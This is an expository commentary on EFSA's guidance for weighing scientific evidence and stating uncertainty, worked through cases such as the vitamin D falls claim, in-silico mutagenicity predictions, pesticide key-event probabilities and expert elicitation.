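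Whatever the criteria suggest, the panel should consider quantitative methods first. If one is practical and appropriate, the panel identifies which aspects of reliability, relevance and consistency the method covers. It then chooses qualitative methods for the remaining aspects and checks that no aspect is missing. Finally, it considers whether it can combine the results directly, for example by building quality scores into a meta-analysis. For the salt question, the panel could pool the urine studies and separately rate how well their participants represent the town. If no quantitative method is suitable, the panel uses only qualitative ones.

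### The case for numbers and the case against

The main argument for using numbers is that they are less ambiguous than words. One risk manager may read "probably safe" as 60% and another as 95%. To do a calculation, the panel must also specify the weight of each study, so critics can change a weight and check whether the conclusion still holds. EFSA prefers numbers wherever they suit the evidence.

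The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken a more cautious position almost two decades earlier in its *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998), which are internal guidance, not regulations. In a passage that Hardy and colleagues quote, the agency says it prefers the phrase "lines of evidence" because it wants less emphasis on balancing numerical weights. It wants assessors to evaluate all the available information, including qualitative evidence, rather than simply reduce their interpretation to "a system of numeric calculations and results".

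One of the agency's own cases supports this view. Farmers applied the pesticide carbofuran as granules, and birds died after eating them. The Federal Register text describes more than 40 incidents involving nearly 30 species. Reviewers found faults in individual field studies, such as a lack of suitable control sites and no data on how many carcasses the searchers missed, but there was so much evidence of deaths that these faults did not change the conclusion of high risk. A scoring scheme that excluded every study below a quality threshold might have discarded much of this evidence. It would also have treated the missing search data as an ordinary fault, even though overlooking carcasses leads to an undercount of deaths and makes the pesticide look safer than it was.

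But EPA also calculated how many lethal doses of carbofuran lay on each square foot of soil, by dividing the number of granules there by the number that would kill half the birds in a laboratory test. The agency objected to relying on a calculation alone, and EFSA's advice to add qualitative methods largely addresses that objection.

Readers tend to remember a precise figure and forget the paragraph that qualifies it. If a panel reports 8.8 grams of salt a day and mentions ten pages later that most of the participants were hospital patients, it has complied with EFSA's advice but may still mislead people. The panel can partly solve this problem through how it presents the results of weighing the evidence.

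### Applying the methods and summarising the results

A panel usually weighs each piece of evidence separately. It may weigh a whole line of evidence at once to save time, but Hardy and colleagues warn that this is harder and less transparent, because assessors must weigh and combine the pieces in one judgement. They recommend putting all the results in one concise table or graph when the panel has used several methods. A graph might show each study's estimate and confidence interval next to a symbol for the study's quality.

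Their mutagenicity example, about a compound with no experimental data, has enough detail for such a table. The nine computer models came from two platforms, VEGA and T.E.S.T., and a program called ToxRead found similar compounds with known results. The numbers under reliability are VEGA's index of how well each of its individual models applies to the compound, and the assessors used 0.8 as the cut-off.

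| Evidence | Mutagenic? | Reliability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VEGA: CAESAR | Yes | 0.719, lower | Predicts for the compound itself |
| VEGA: SARpy | No | 0.853, higher | Same |
| VEGA: ISS | No | 0.786, lower | Same |
| VEGA: KNN | No | 0.819, higher | Same |
| VEGA: consensus | No | No index given | Same |
| T.E.S.T.: four methods | No | Passed the platform's own filter | Same |
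| ToxRead: four similar compounds | No | No index given | Indirect |
| ToxRead: one similar compound | Yes | Result accepted | Set aside because of its epoxide group |

The table separates the reasons for discounting the two positive results. The assessors marked CAESAR down on reliability because its low index means the model may not work well for this kind of compound. They set aside the result for the similar compound because of its low relevance, which better laboratory work on that compound would not change.

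The table also shows how much depends on the cut-off of 0.8. The index for ISS (0.786) is exactly midway between those for CAESAR and SARpy, and only slightly below that for KNN (0.819). Drawing a sharp line between ISS and KNN needs a reason, and the example doesn't give one. The guidance's summary is also inconsistent, because it describes the platforms' results as reliable in general but then records lower reliability for two of the four individual VEGA models.

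The assessors used "informed expert judgement" to reach their final estimate, a probability of about 90% that the compound is not mutagenic, and they give no derivation. The estimate is close to the share of models that predicted no mutagenicity, which was eight of nine, or 89%. But that share counts all the models equally, although the assessors had just distinguished between them, and it counts the consensus models alongside the models they summarise. Counting only VEGA's individual models would have given 75%, and keeping only those above 0.8 would have given 100%. None of these shares is the probability that the compound is not mutagenic, because the models could all make the same mistake. The assessors may have had a better basis for 90%, but a reader who disagrees has no specific reasoning to challenge.

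The figure also covers only the models' predictions of one test, in which a laboratory looks for mutations in bacteria. The summary table gives the question as the "hazard identification" of a new contaminant, which could include many other kinds of harm. Even for damage to genetic material, EFSA's basic requirements for food additives include a test on mammalian cells as well as the bacterial one. Every row of the table would be less relevant to this broader question.

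### Compliance labels and combined scores

A panel can complete all the substeps and still not check the evidence properly, for example by accepting a certificate of compliance with good laboratory practice (GLP) as proof of reliability. GLP is a quality system for how laboratories plan, perform and record studies. It makes errors and fraud easier to find, but a laboratory can follow it perfectly while running a badly designed study. Hardy and colleagues warn that some approaches emphasise GLP and give less attention to bias.

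The guidance's potassium polyaspartate example comes close to treating compliance with test guidelines as enough to show that a study is reliable. Its method for weighing the toxicity studies states that recognised laboratories carried them out and reported them according to the relevant guidelines and good laboratory practice. It doesn't mention a separate check for bias, such as whether the staff who examined the rats knew which had received the additive. Compliance is useful evidence of reliability because the guidelines may address some of these problems, but the panel should still identify which sources of bias they control and check the others itself.

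When the feed panel assessed maduramicin, the drug for chickens, it first compared the studies with the official requirements, then examined their design and whether their results were coherent. If it had looked only for a compliance statement, it could have missed that the feed in one study contained the wrong concentration of the drug.

Combining several qualities into one score causes a different problem, because the total doesn't show which quality was poor. Suppose a panel rates evidence about the town's salt intake from 0 to 5 for reliability and for relevance. Urine measurements from hospital patients on a low-salt diet might get 5 and 1, while food diaries from the town get 1 and 5. Both score 6, but the panel should treat them very differently. It can correct the diaries for what people forget to record, but it can't correct for the patients' unrepresentative diet. Adding the scores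 would also give completely irrelevant evidence 5 points out of 10 if it was fully reliable.

EFSA's work on pesticides that affect the nervous system also shows how a total score can hide differences in the evidence. Beta-cyfluthrin and dicofol each have three plus signs across the four lines of evidence. Dicofol's effect increased with the dose, but its mechanism was unknown. Beta-cyfluthrin had a presumed mechanism, but its effect appeared only at the highest dose. After considering these differences, the experts estimated a 40% probability that dicofol's effects add to those of a reference pesticide, and a 33% probability for beta-cyfluthrin.

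Other organisations have kept the judgements separate. The review *Can Use of Digital Technologies by People with Dementia Improve Self-Management* used a scheme from education and social policy research that rates each study on its own quality, on whether its design suits the review question, and on how closely its participants, treatment and outcomes match that question. The reviewers give an overall rating only after these three. Two reviewers rated every study independently, so they could see where they disagreed.

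*A critical review and weight of evidence approach for assessing the bioaccumulation*, a study of how the pollutant phenanthrene builds up in aquatic life, describes a scheme from the OECD, which sets international standards for testing chemicals. Assessors first evaluate the reliability, uncertainty and relevance of the data, then assign weights. A panel that follows EFSA could also keep these steps separate by adding a column for the overall weight to its summary table and keeping the individual ratings beside it.

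## Integrating the lines of evidence

Hardy and colleagues ask a panel to turn its evidence ratings into an answer in four substeps. The panel sets out how the evidence fits together, checks whether the results agree, applies the method it chose earlier, and draws a conclusion. EFSA's vitamin D assessment is a good test of these substeps because later, much larger trials came out differently.

### Making the conceptual model explicit

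Combining evidence always relies on a conceptual model, which describes how the pieces and lines of evidence fit together to answer the question and how they depend on one another. Panels often leave this model unstated. Hardy and colleagues suggest writing it down as a flow chart or a list of logical steps, whether experts or a computer will combine the evidence.

For standalone lines, the model has to cover how the panel combines evidence of different weight. For complementary lines, it also has to specify what each line contributes. The feed panel's assessment of the chicken drug maduramicin had three lines: how well the birds tolerate the drug, how it affects microbes, and whether it is compatible with the antibiotic tiamulin. Averaging them would make no sense, because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The panel instead drew a separate conclusion on each.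 It could not work out a margin of safety, thought harm to the gut bacteria unlikely, and advised against using the drug with tiamulin.

Other questions need several lines of evidence because no single test is good enough. EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms assessed whether two new proteins in the soybean MON 87769 were safe to eat. It considered where the genes came from, compared the proteins with known toxins and allergens, and checked whether the digestive enzyme pepsin breaks them down. Only some allergens survive pepsin, so a protein that breaks down could still cause an allergy. The panel's model was that several weak reasons to think the proteins are safe add up to a stronger one. That is reasonable if the reasons are independent, which a panel can check more easily once it has written the model down.

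### When the results disagree

Hardy and colleagues don't accept disagreement with other studies, by itself, as a reason to call a study unreliable, though that is the easiest response. A panel that discards studies for disagreeing with the rest will always end up with consistent evidence, whatever the truth is.

The panel should first ask whether the differences in reliability and relevance it has already recorded explain the gap. In the salt example, they could not explain why the food diaries gave 12 grams a day and the urine measurements 9, because diarists tend to leave things out. The panel then has three places to look:

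- **A fault it has missed.** Some diarists may have recorded the salt for the whole family's dinner as their own.
- **A mistake in the conceptual model.** The panel may have assumed that all the salt people eat leaves the body in urine, when people who work outdoors in hot weather also lose salt in sweat.
- **A question with two correct answers.** The diaries may come mostly from men and the urine samples mostly from women. The panel should then ask about men and women separately.

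If none of these explains the gap, the panel keeps both results and treats the disagreement as part of the uncertainty. For example, it might report a range of 8 to 13 grams. It should not report only the midpoint, 10.5 grams, because that would hide the disagreement.

One weakness of this rule is that a clever panel can nearly always think of a hidden fault. An explanation that merely fits has little value, so the panel should look for one it can test. If it suspects the difference is between men and women, it can compare the men's diaries with the men's urine samples.

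Agreement between studies needs checking too. Hardy and colleagues treat the quantity and diversity of evidence as part of consistency, because agreement means more when it comes from many studies of different kinds. Ten diary surveys that all miss the salt people add at the table would all underestimate salt intake, even if their results agreed.

### Good's definition and the arithmetic of dependence

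The statistician I. J. Good gave "weight of evidence" an exact meaning. Hardy and colleagues list his definition among others but don't require panels to use it:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the alternative is true)

The fraction inside the brackets is called the likelihood ratio, or in this setting the Bayes factor. Suppose a study would find fewer falls 80% of the time if vitamin D works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A study that finds fewer falls then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The panel updates the odds that vitamin D works by multiplying them by this ratio. Multiplying ratios adds their logarithms, so Good's quantity adds up across studies as weights do. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6, so two such studies together weigh about 1.2 if they are independent.

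The table starts from even odds and shows what a second line of evidence adds.

| Evidence | Odds that vitamin D works | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One line with a ratio of 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A second, independent line with a ratio of 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| A second line that only repeats the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A second line that partly overlaps and adds a ratio of 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

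A panel that mistakes a repeat for independent evidence reduces its stated doubt from 20% to 6% without having learned anything.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger, as Hardy and colleagues note. Suppose one blood test gives false positives only in smokers and another only in non-smokers. If the same person tests positive on both, at least one result must be correct, so the person has the condition. Two independent tests with the same error rates would leave some doubt.

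The final probability also depends on the starting odds. If a panel had initially thought vitamin D unlikely to work, at odds of 1 to 4, the two independent lines would raise the odds only to 4 to 1. Experts who start from different odds can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so it is useful to debate.

A panel will rarely know whether a ratio should be 3 or 5. But even a rough attempt forces it to ask how likely the evidence would have been if vitamin D did nothing, a question it could easily skip in an ordinary discussion.

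### From the vitamin D trials to a conclusion

Hardy and colleagues advise panels to combine the most closely related evidence first. They integrate the pieces within each line, and then the lines with one another. For vitamin D and falls, the nutrition panel had three lines:

| Line of evidence | Result within the line | Role in the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six randomised trials | Five found fewer falls, one found no effect | Main basis |
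| Five observational studies | Inconsistent, with possible confounding | Dismissed |
| How vitamin D might work | An effect through the muscles is plausible but not established | Combined with the trials by discussion |

*Scientific Opinion on the substantiation of a health claim* (Tetens, 2011) reports that the trial that found no effect took place in nursing homes and was designed mainly to measure vitamin D status, whereas the other five had falls as their main outcome. The panel therefore thought the trial might have been too small to detect an effect on falls. This is the kind of explanation the rule on inconsistency requires, because it concerns the trial's design and not its result. The panel could also have tested the explanation by checking whether the trial's confidence interval included a reduction as large as the other five found. If it did, there was no real conflict. The opinion's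 summary doesn't give the interval.

The pooled relative risk at 800 to 1,000 units a day was 0.83 (0.75 to 0.92). The panel adjusted for publication bias using the Copas model, which estimates what the result would be if studies with disappointing findings were less likely to be published. The estimate rose only to 0.85 (0.75 to 0.96). This small change is reassuring, but with only six trials, missing ones are hard to detect.

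The nutrition panel concluded that vitamin D reduces the risk of falling. According to Tetens, it considered both that five trials had found fewer falls and that pooling the trials showed a significant reduction. This differs from the later guidance, which states that the panel had never relied on meta-analysis to judge cause and effect. Listing both findings also presents the same data twice, because pooling can show how large the effect is and how precisely it is estimated but adds no new participants.

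The third line also overlaps with the first. Three trials, probably among the five, found that people who took vitamin D had fewer falls and better body sway, muscle function or strength. If the vitamin D group in one of these trials happened to be fitter from the start, both its balance and its record of falls would look better. Observational studies had found no consistent link between vitamin D status and muscle strength, and the panel considered the connection still unproven.

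Suppose a panel gave a likelihood ratio of 4 to each of the three supporting points: the five trials, the pooled result and the mechanism. If it treated them as independent, the odds would be 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the second and third only repeated the first, the odds would be 4 to 1. The correct odds lie between these, since the mechanism also rests on general knowledge about muscles. A written conceptual model would have had to show this overlap.

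The model also included the assumption that vitamin D works without extra calcium. The five trials that found an effect could not test this, because both groups in each trial took calcium and only one also took vitamin D. The panel thought the assumption was right because, apart from building bone, calcium's functions in the body don't depend on how much of it people eat. That may be right, but it is an argument from physiology, and the claim the panel approved mentions only vitamin D.

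### Dismissing the observational studies

The panel dismissed the five observational studies because their results were inconsistent and possibly confounded. Confounding is a good reason to give such studies little weight, because randomised trials largely avoid it.

Inconsistency is a weaker reason to dismiss a line of evidence. In Good's terms, dismissing a line means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which treats its results as equally likely whether or not vitamin D works. If vitamin D reduced falls by 17%, the studies should have tended to show a reduction, unless confounding hid it. The panel therefore needed to consider which way confounding probably biased the results. If healthier people had more vitamin D, it would look better than it is, and mixed results would count slightly against an effect. If doctors gave supplements mainly to frail patients, vitamin D would look worse than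 it is, and the panel could learn little from the same results.

Giving the observational studies a modest weight might not have changed the conclusion. If the other evidence had given odds of 16 to 1 and the observational studies had a likelihood ratio of one half, the odds would have fallen to 8 to 1 and the probability from 94% to 89%. Readers could then have judged whether the difference mattered.

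The literature search was also a problem. The company that wanted to make the claim searched PubMed for clinical trials, randomised trials and meta-analyses in English, which produced 73 publications, and found another 17 by hand. A search with those limits would miss most observational studies, so the five observational studies it submitted may not have been typical. That is another reason not to trust them much, but a better search would address it.

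The panel on genetically modified organisms handled a similar decision better. Mice in one study swallowed a single dose of the new soybean proteins without harm, but the panel gave the study little value because people and animals would eat the soybean repeatedly. It based this judgement on the study's relevance, not its result. The study also favoured the product, so setting it aside could not make the soybean look safer. The nutrition panel set aside a line of evidence that did not clearly support its conclusion, and that decision needs a fuller explanation.

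### What later trials found

The European Commission authorised the claim in 2014 through *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1228/2014*, which cited EFSA's finding of cause and effect. In *New EU health claim confirms link between vitamin D and reduced risk* (2014), Nutrition Insight told food and supplement makers that they could now advertise a scientifically proven way to reduce fractures.

Ten years later, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent group that advises on preventive care, took the opposite view. Its draft recommendation, *Vitamin D, Calcium, or Combined Supplementation for the Primary Prevention of Falls* (2024), advises people aged 60 and over who live at home against taking vitamin D to prevent falls. In eight trials with 36,744 participants, the relative risk of falling at least once was 0.99 (0.97 to 1.01), or about 5 fewer people falling per 1,000 (from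 15 fewer to 5 more). The Task Force also found about 2 extra cases of kidney stones per 1,000 people among those who took vitamin D with or without calcium.

An earlier meta-analysis described in *Effects of vitamin D in the elderly population* also had eight trials but was much smaller, with 2,426 participants in total. A re-analysis found that doses of 700 to 1,000 units reduced the odds of falling by about a third. For lower doses, the odds ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.87, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

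Random error doesn't convincingly explain the gap between EFSA's result and the Task Force's. Even with EFSA's adjusted figure of 0.85, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if both sets of trials were measuring the same effect. Under the rule on inconsistency, the next step is to compare what the trials measured. The Task Force excluded studies of people with known vitamin D deficiency, and nearly all its trials on falls tested vitamin D without calcium. It found no difference between doses above and below 400 units a day, but that comparison doesn't isolate the 800 to 1,000 units that EFSA considered effective.

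Another possibility is that vitamin D prevents falls only in people who lack it. *Effect of vitamin D, calcium, or combined supplementation on fall prevention* is a network meta-analysis, which can compare several doses even when no trial tested them against each other. It still found fewer falls at 800 to 1,000 units a day. In studies that included both sexes, for example, the relative risk was 0.86 (0.70 to 0.99). But it found no significant benefit for people who already had more than 50 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, or for those who took occasional large doses. Subgroup results are often due to chance, and the lack of a significant effect in one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. A trial in people with low vitamin D would be a better test.

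EFSA has since reviewed some of the newer trials in its *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for vitamin D*, to assess whether high doses cause falls. It found no increased risk at 20 to 80 micrograms (800 to 3,200 units) a day. That doesn't show whether such doses prevent falls.

Had the nutrition panel followed the 2017 procedure in 2011, it would have exposed several weaknesses, though it could not have predicted a relative risk of 0.99, which was outside both of the panel's confidence intervals. The supporting evidence overlapped, there was no clear relationship between dose and effect, and the panel had dismissed one line of evidence without working out what it implied. The question also covered everyone over 60, whether or not they were short of vitamin D. If the panel had been required to give a probability, it might have said 80% or 85% instead of saying that cause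 and effect had "been established". The Commission could then have asked for a larger trial before it authorised the claim, though EU law might not have made that easy.

### Counting studies for and against

Some reviewers integrate evidence by counting how many studies found an effect. *Vitamin D and Bone Health; Potential Mechanisms*, a review of earlier trials, reports significantly fewer falls in two of six trials of vitamin D alone and in seven of nine trials of vitamin D with calcium. It concludes that vitamin D appears to work better with calcium.

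The count doesn't support that conclusion well. If calcium made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 14% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables. The count also doesn't account for differences in the trials' size, dose and participants, so a trial of 100 people counts as much as one of 10,000.

Counting significant results can also hide a real effect. Suppose five trials of the same size each find a relative risk of 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.03. None is significant by itself, so the count is zero out of five. Pooling them gives a relative risk of 0.85 with an interval from 0.78 to 0.93, which is fairly strong evidence of a benefit. More small trials like these would strengthen the pooled evidence while adding to the number of non-significant results.

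The nutrition panel's "five out of six" comes close to just counting trials, but the panel also discussed why the sixth trial differed and calculated a pooled estimate. A panel with less numerical data has more reason to worry about relying on a count. If it can't pool its studies, it should at least say how large and how reliable the studies on each side are.

### Developing a conclusion that readers can trace

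In the last substep, the panel adds any combined results, such as a pooled estimate, to its summary table. It then decides how to express the possible answers and the support for each. If its methods have left something out, experts have to combine the results by judgement. They can do this through discussion or a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities. The panel has more reason to use the structured procedure when a decision depends heavily on the experts' judgement.

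A formal procedure doesn't guarantee that readers can follow the reasoning. In an example from EFSA's work on pesticides that affect the nervous system, experts compared four pesticides with a reference pesticide, oxamyl. They gave acetamiprid the highest probability, 50%, that its effects add to oxamyl's. Acetamiprid has the maximum two plus signs for its mechanism of action, but a pesticide gets these if its mechanism is known, whether or not it matches oxamyl's. Oxamyl blocks an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger between nerves, while acetamiprid activates the receptors for that messenger.

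These could lead to the same effect further along, or the difference could be a reason to expect separate effects. A reader can't tell from the table whether the known mechanism raised or lowered the probability, although the experts may well have discussed this, and 50% may be a sensible compromise. As with the 90% estimate in the mutagenicity example, only the experts who took part know how they turned the ratings into a number.

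The panel could fix this by writing one sentence for each line of evidence, stating whether it raised or lowered the probability and by roughly how much. For acetamiprid, the sentence on mechanism might read: "The mechanism is known but differs from oxamyl's, so we lowered our estimate, though both pesticides affect the same messenger."

The vitamin D conclusion has a similar gap. The trials gave people supplements of 800 to 1,000 units a day, on top of their intake from food. The company had asked for a claim based on an additional intake of 700 to 1,000 units, but the panel set the condition at 800 units a day "from all sources", which includes food. Someone who gets 200 units from food could meet it with a supplement of 600, and the panel had said it could draw no conclusion from the trials about doses of 200 to 600. Neither the opinion's summary nor the guidance's table explains the change.

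## Stating uncertainty and reporting the result

The nutrition panel concluded that vitamin D reduces falls but gave no probability, so the European Commission could not tell how much doubt remained. EFSA now expects panels to analyse uncertainty separately after integrating their evidence. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains how. Every EFSA panel tried a draft of this guidance on at least one assessment during a one-year trial, and EFSA now applies it unconditionally. A longer companion opinion, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), gives the reasoning behind it.

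### What the weighing leaves out

When a panel weighs and integrates evidence, it already deals with doubts about reliability, relevance and consistency. The confidence interval around a pooled estimate, for example, states part of the uncertainty, and the panel doesn't have to analyse that part again. Hardy and colleagues leave these matters to the uncertainty analysis:

- evidence that the search missed, for instance because of its search terms;
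- evidence that the panel found but excluded;
- the choice of methods, and how well the panel applied them;
- the panel's own judgements about reliability, relevance and consistency;
- anything the panel deliberately set aside while integrating the evidence.

In the vitamin D assessment, the interval of 0.75 to 0.92 around the pooled risk ratio reflects random error in six trials. It doesn't cover the possibility that the company's English-language search missed trials, or that the panel was wrong to dismiss the observational studies, so a reader who takes it as the whole uncertainty will be too confident.

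Benford and colleagues ask assessors to check every part of an assessment and list the sources of uncertainty they find. Their checklist covers the inputs (measurement error, missing studies, extrapolation from one group to another) and the methods (factors left out of a model, fixed values, links between parts of the assessment). The checklist is only a prompt for finding uncertainties, and they advise against spending much time deciding which category a doubt belongs to.

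A standardised assessment needs much less work, because its fixed safety factors already allow for the usual uncertainties. The panel looks only for uncertainties the procedure doesn't cover, such as those arising from a study that departed from the official test guideline. If it finds none, it reports that it checked. This is safe only if somebody has tested whether the procedure is cautious enough, and Benford and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have happened for every procedure.

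### The possible answers and their probabilities

EFSA requires the final conclusion to give the range of possible answers and their probabilities, in numbers if possible. Hardy and colleagues warn that if a panel can't give numbers, each probability could lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the panel should consider whether its evidence supports any conclusion.

If a panel reads 40 studies and then writes that an additive "may cause harm", its wording is compatible with a probability of 1% or 99%. If the panel considers 99% absurd, it has already ruled out part of the scale and can report the rest as a range.

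To give a probability, the panel also needs a precise question. Benford and colleagues suggest describing a study that could, at least in principle, answer the question. They also recommend checking each word, because "high" is ambiguous, and "safe" and "negligible" involve a decision that belongs to the risk manager. A panel could replace "Is the town's salt intake high?" with "Do the town's adults eat more than 10 grams of salt a day on average this year?" It can give a probability for a yes-or-no question like this even if it reached its view entirely through discussion.

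EFSA recommends a standard scale, which it adapted from the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change:

| Probability | Term |
| --- | --- |
| 99–100% | Almost certain |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely |
| 66–90% | Likely |
| 33–66% | About as likely as not |
| 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 0–1% | Almost impossible |
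| Over 50% | *Additional option:* more likely than not |
| 0–100% | *Additional option:* inconclusive, cannot conclude or unknown |

Experts choose a row by its numbers rather than its words. They can combine neighbouring rows, use a different range or give an exact figure. If they are very unsure, they can start with the whole scale and rule out any ranges they don't find credible. If they can't rule any out, they report the question as inconclusive.

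A panel should always give the numerical range with a probability term, as in "likely (66–90% probability)". EFSA's opinion on mad cow disease, *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, puts the numbers before the words.

The scale expresses how sure the panel is, not how common something is. "There is a 10–33% probability that average salt intake exceeds 10 grams" uses the scale correctly. "Between 10% and 33% of adults eat more than 10 grams" instead describes differences among people, and the panel could be almost certain of it or have no idea whether it is true.

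Panels often have to combine several uncertain numbers. In an example from Benford and colleagues, experts judge that there is less than a 10% probability that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram, and less than a 5% probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kilograms a day. Intake of the chemical can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams a day only if at least one of these limits is exceeded, so the probability of this is below 10 + 5 = 15%, even if the two uncertainties are linked. Assuming independence would lower the bound only to 14.5%, so the panel loses little by not doing so.

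### Unqualified conclusions and unquantified doubts

Some laws require a plain answer, such as "safe" or "not safe", without a probability. A panel can give one if it has agreed with the decision-makers what probability is close enough to 0% or 100% for their purpose. Benford and colleagues call this practical certainty. The agreed probability depends on the decision, including the costs and benefits of the options.

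Suppose the two sides agree that an unqualified conclusion requires 95% certainty. If the panel is 97% sure that an additive doesn't damage the liver, it can write "does not damage the liver". If it is 85% sure, it has to report that it cannot conclude. An unqualified sentence therefore has a definite meaning only for readers who know the agreed level. For example, the nutrition panel wrote that cause and effect had "been established", and a reader would need that level to know whether this meant 80% or 99% certainty.

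Under the rule, "cannot conclude" covers both a 50% and a 94% probability. A risk manager may want to act at 94%, so the panel should state the probability somewhere in its report even if the law keeps it out of the conclusion.

Experts may be unable to include some doubts in their probability. In that case they give a probability for everything else and describe the remaining doubts in words next to it. For each one, they state

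- which part of the assessment it affects;
- what causes it;
- why they could not quantify it;
- what they assumed about it;
- how further work could reduce it or make it quantifiable.

When assessors cannot include a doubt in their probability, they must not call it "minor", "large" or "unlikely". If they know enough to use those words, they know enough to adjust the probability, and Benford and colleagues tell them to do so. This rules out the common practice of listing ten limitations, calling them all minor and leaving the conclusion unchanged.

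For the salt question, the panel might have measurements only from March and no idea how intake changes over the year. It could write: "Our probabilities assume that March is typical of the whole year. We have no data from other months and could not judge how different they are. Repeating the measurements in August would help." The probabilities would be conditional on that assumption even if the panel didn't state it, but readers wouldn't know.

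No panel can account for problems that nobody has thought of. This applies to all scientific work, so EFSA doesn't require each report to mention it.

### Eliciting probabilities from experts

Data can sometimes supply a probability directly, but nearly every case-specific assessment also needs expert judgement. Expert knowledge elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining it. Benford and colleagues require the same basic steps whichever version a panel uses:

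1. Define the question so that it has one correct answer.
2. Select experts with the right knowledge, and give them basic training in judging probabilities.
3. Decide whether they will give a single probability, a range, or a distribution over possible values.
4. Review the available evidence.
5. Ask for the judgements in a way that counteracts psychological biases, such as overconfidence.
6. Record the judgements and the reasons for them.

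For the fifth step, a facilitator might ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible salt intake before asking for the most likely value. Experts who give the most likely value first tend to set their limits too close to it.

A formal elicitation needs a trained leader and a lot of time, while a working group can make a quick judgement in an ordinary meeting. Benford and colleagues suggest using quick methods to find out which uncertainties matter most, and then assessing those formally.

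EFSA's guidance doesn't prescribe one way to handle disagreement among experts. Suppose three experts put the probability that a town's average salt intake exceeds 10 grams at 20%, 30% and 70%. The facilitator should ask for their reasons before using the numbers. The third expert may know that a large local employer serves very salty lunches, and the others may revise their estimates when they hear this. Or she may have thought the question was only about men, in which case it needs rewording.

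If the experts' estimates still differ, the panel could average them, which gives 40%, a figure none of the three proposed. It could instead report 20–70%, which is less convenient for a risk manager but includes all three estimates. The experts could also discuss the evidence until they agree on a figure or range that represents the group.

EFSA's working groups have used this last approach. In *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, on atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, the members discussed the results, the data and their weaknesses, then agreed on probability ranges by consensus. They said the ranges did not come from precise calculations. The gelatine opinion combined both approaches. A statistical model covered the uncertainty about how much infectivity the gelatine from one infected animal's bones contains, and the working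 group judged by consensus how much the remaining uncertainties mattered.

When a panel works by consensus, its most senior or most stubborn member may decide the answer. Collecting written estimates before the discussion starts reduces this risk. EFSA's reporting rule also helps. The report names the experts and gives their judgements and reasoning without attributing them to individuals, so readers can see how far apart the estimates were and nobody has to defend an unpopular one in public. Experts who agree may still be wrong, for example if they all learned from the same textbook and repeat its mistakes.

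### Does a pesticide share a key event with oxamyl?

EFSA's work on pesticides that affect the nervous system shows what elicited probabilities add to ratings, and how a rating can fail to answer the question. People eat traces of many pesticides at once. If two of them harm the body in the same way, assessors can add their doses together, as if one were a diluted form of the other. EFSA's pesticides panel had grouped pesticides that cause similar effects, but often did not know whether they also work in the same way. Adding the doses of every pesticide in such a group could greatly overestimate the risk.

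Hardy and colleagues therefore describe a method for judging each pesticide against a reference, oxamyl, which had consistent and robust data. Assessors judge whether the pesticide has a significant effect on the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as salivation. They also judge whether it shares a key event with oxamyl, such as a biochemical change, and whether that event causes the harm.

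The assessors rated four lines of evidence:

- **Dose.** Two plus signs if the effect depends on the dose, one if it appears only at the highest dose.
- **Clinical signs.** One plus sign if the effect is visible in the animal.
- **Biochemistry.** Two plus signs if a biochemical change depends on the dose, one if it appears only at the highest dose.
- **Mechanism.** Two plus signs if the mechanism is known, one if it is presumed.

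Experts then estimated the probability that the answer to the whole question was yes. They did not use the total number of plus signs, which the table includes for comparison.

| Pesticide | Dose | Clinical signs | Biochemistry | Mechanism | Total | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxamyl (reference) | ++ | + | ++ | ++ | 7 | 100% |
| Acetamiprid | ++ | + | 0 | ++ | 5 | 50% |
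| Dicofol | ++ | + | 0 | 0 | 3 | 40% |
| Beta-cyfluthrin | + | + | 0 | + | 3 | 33% |
| Tebuconazole | + | + | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30% |

Dicofol and beta-cyfluthrin have the same total but different probabilities, because a total doesn't show which lines of evidence are strong. Dicofol's probability of 40% can also be used in a later calculation, where a total of three has no defined meaning. For example, a model of combined exposure can include dicofol in 40% of its runs.

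Dicofol, beta-cyfluthrin and tebuconazole each probably don't share a key event with oxamyl. But if the three judgements are independent, the probability that none of them shares one is 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.70, or about 28%, so there is about a 72% probability that at least one does. A risk manager who looked at each pesticide separately and left out all three would therefore probably underestimate the combined risk.

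The mechanism line has a more serious problem. It scores whether a mechanism is known, but the question is whether oxamyl shares it. Acetamiprid gets two plus signs although its mechanism differs. A pesticide known to work in an unrelated way would also get two plus signs, though its probability should be close to zero.

These marks may have pulled the estimates up. Acetamiprid and dicofol have the same ratings except for mechanism, and acetamiprid's probability is 10 points higher. Beta-cyfluthrin and tebuconazole also differ only in their mechanism rating, and the one with a presumed mechanism is 3 points higher. This is weak evidence, because the experts also saw details that the ratings leave out. Acetamiprid affected rats at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while dicofol had no effect at 25 and affected them at 250. The experts may also have thought that acetamiprid's mechanism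 was close enough to oxamyl's to count in its favour.

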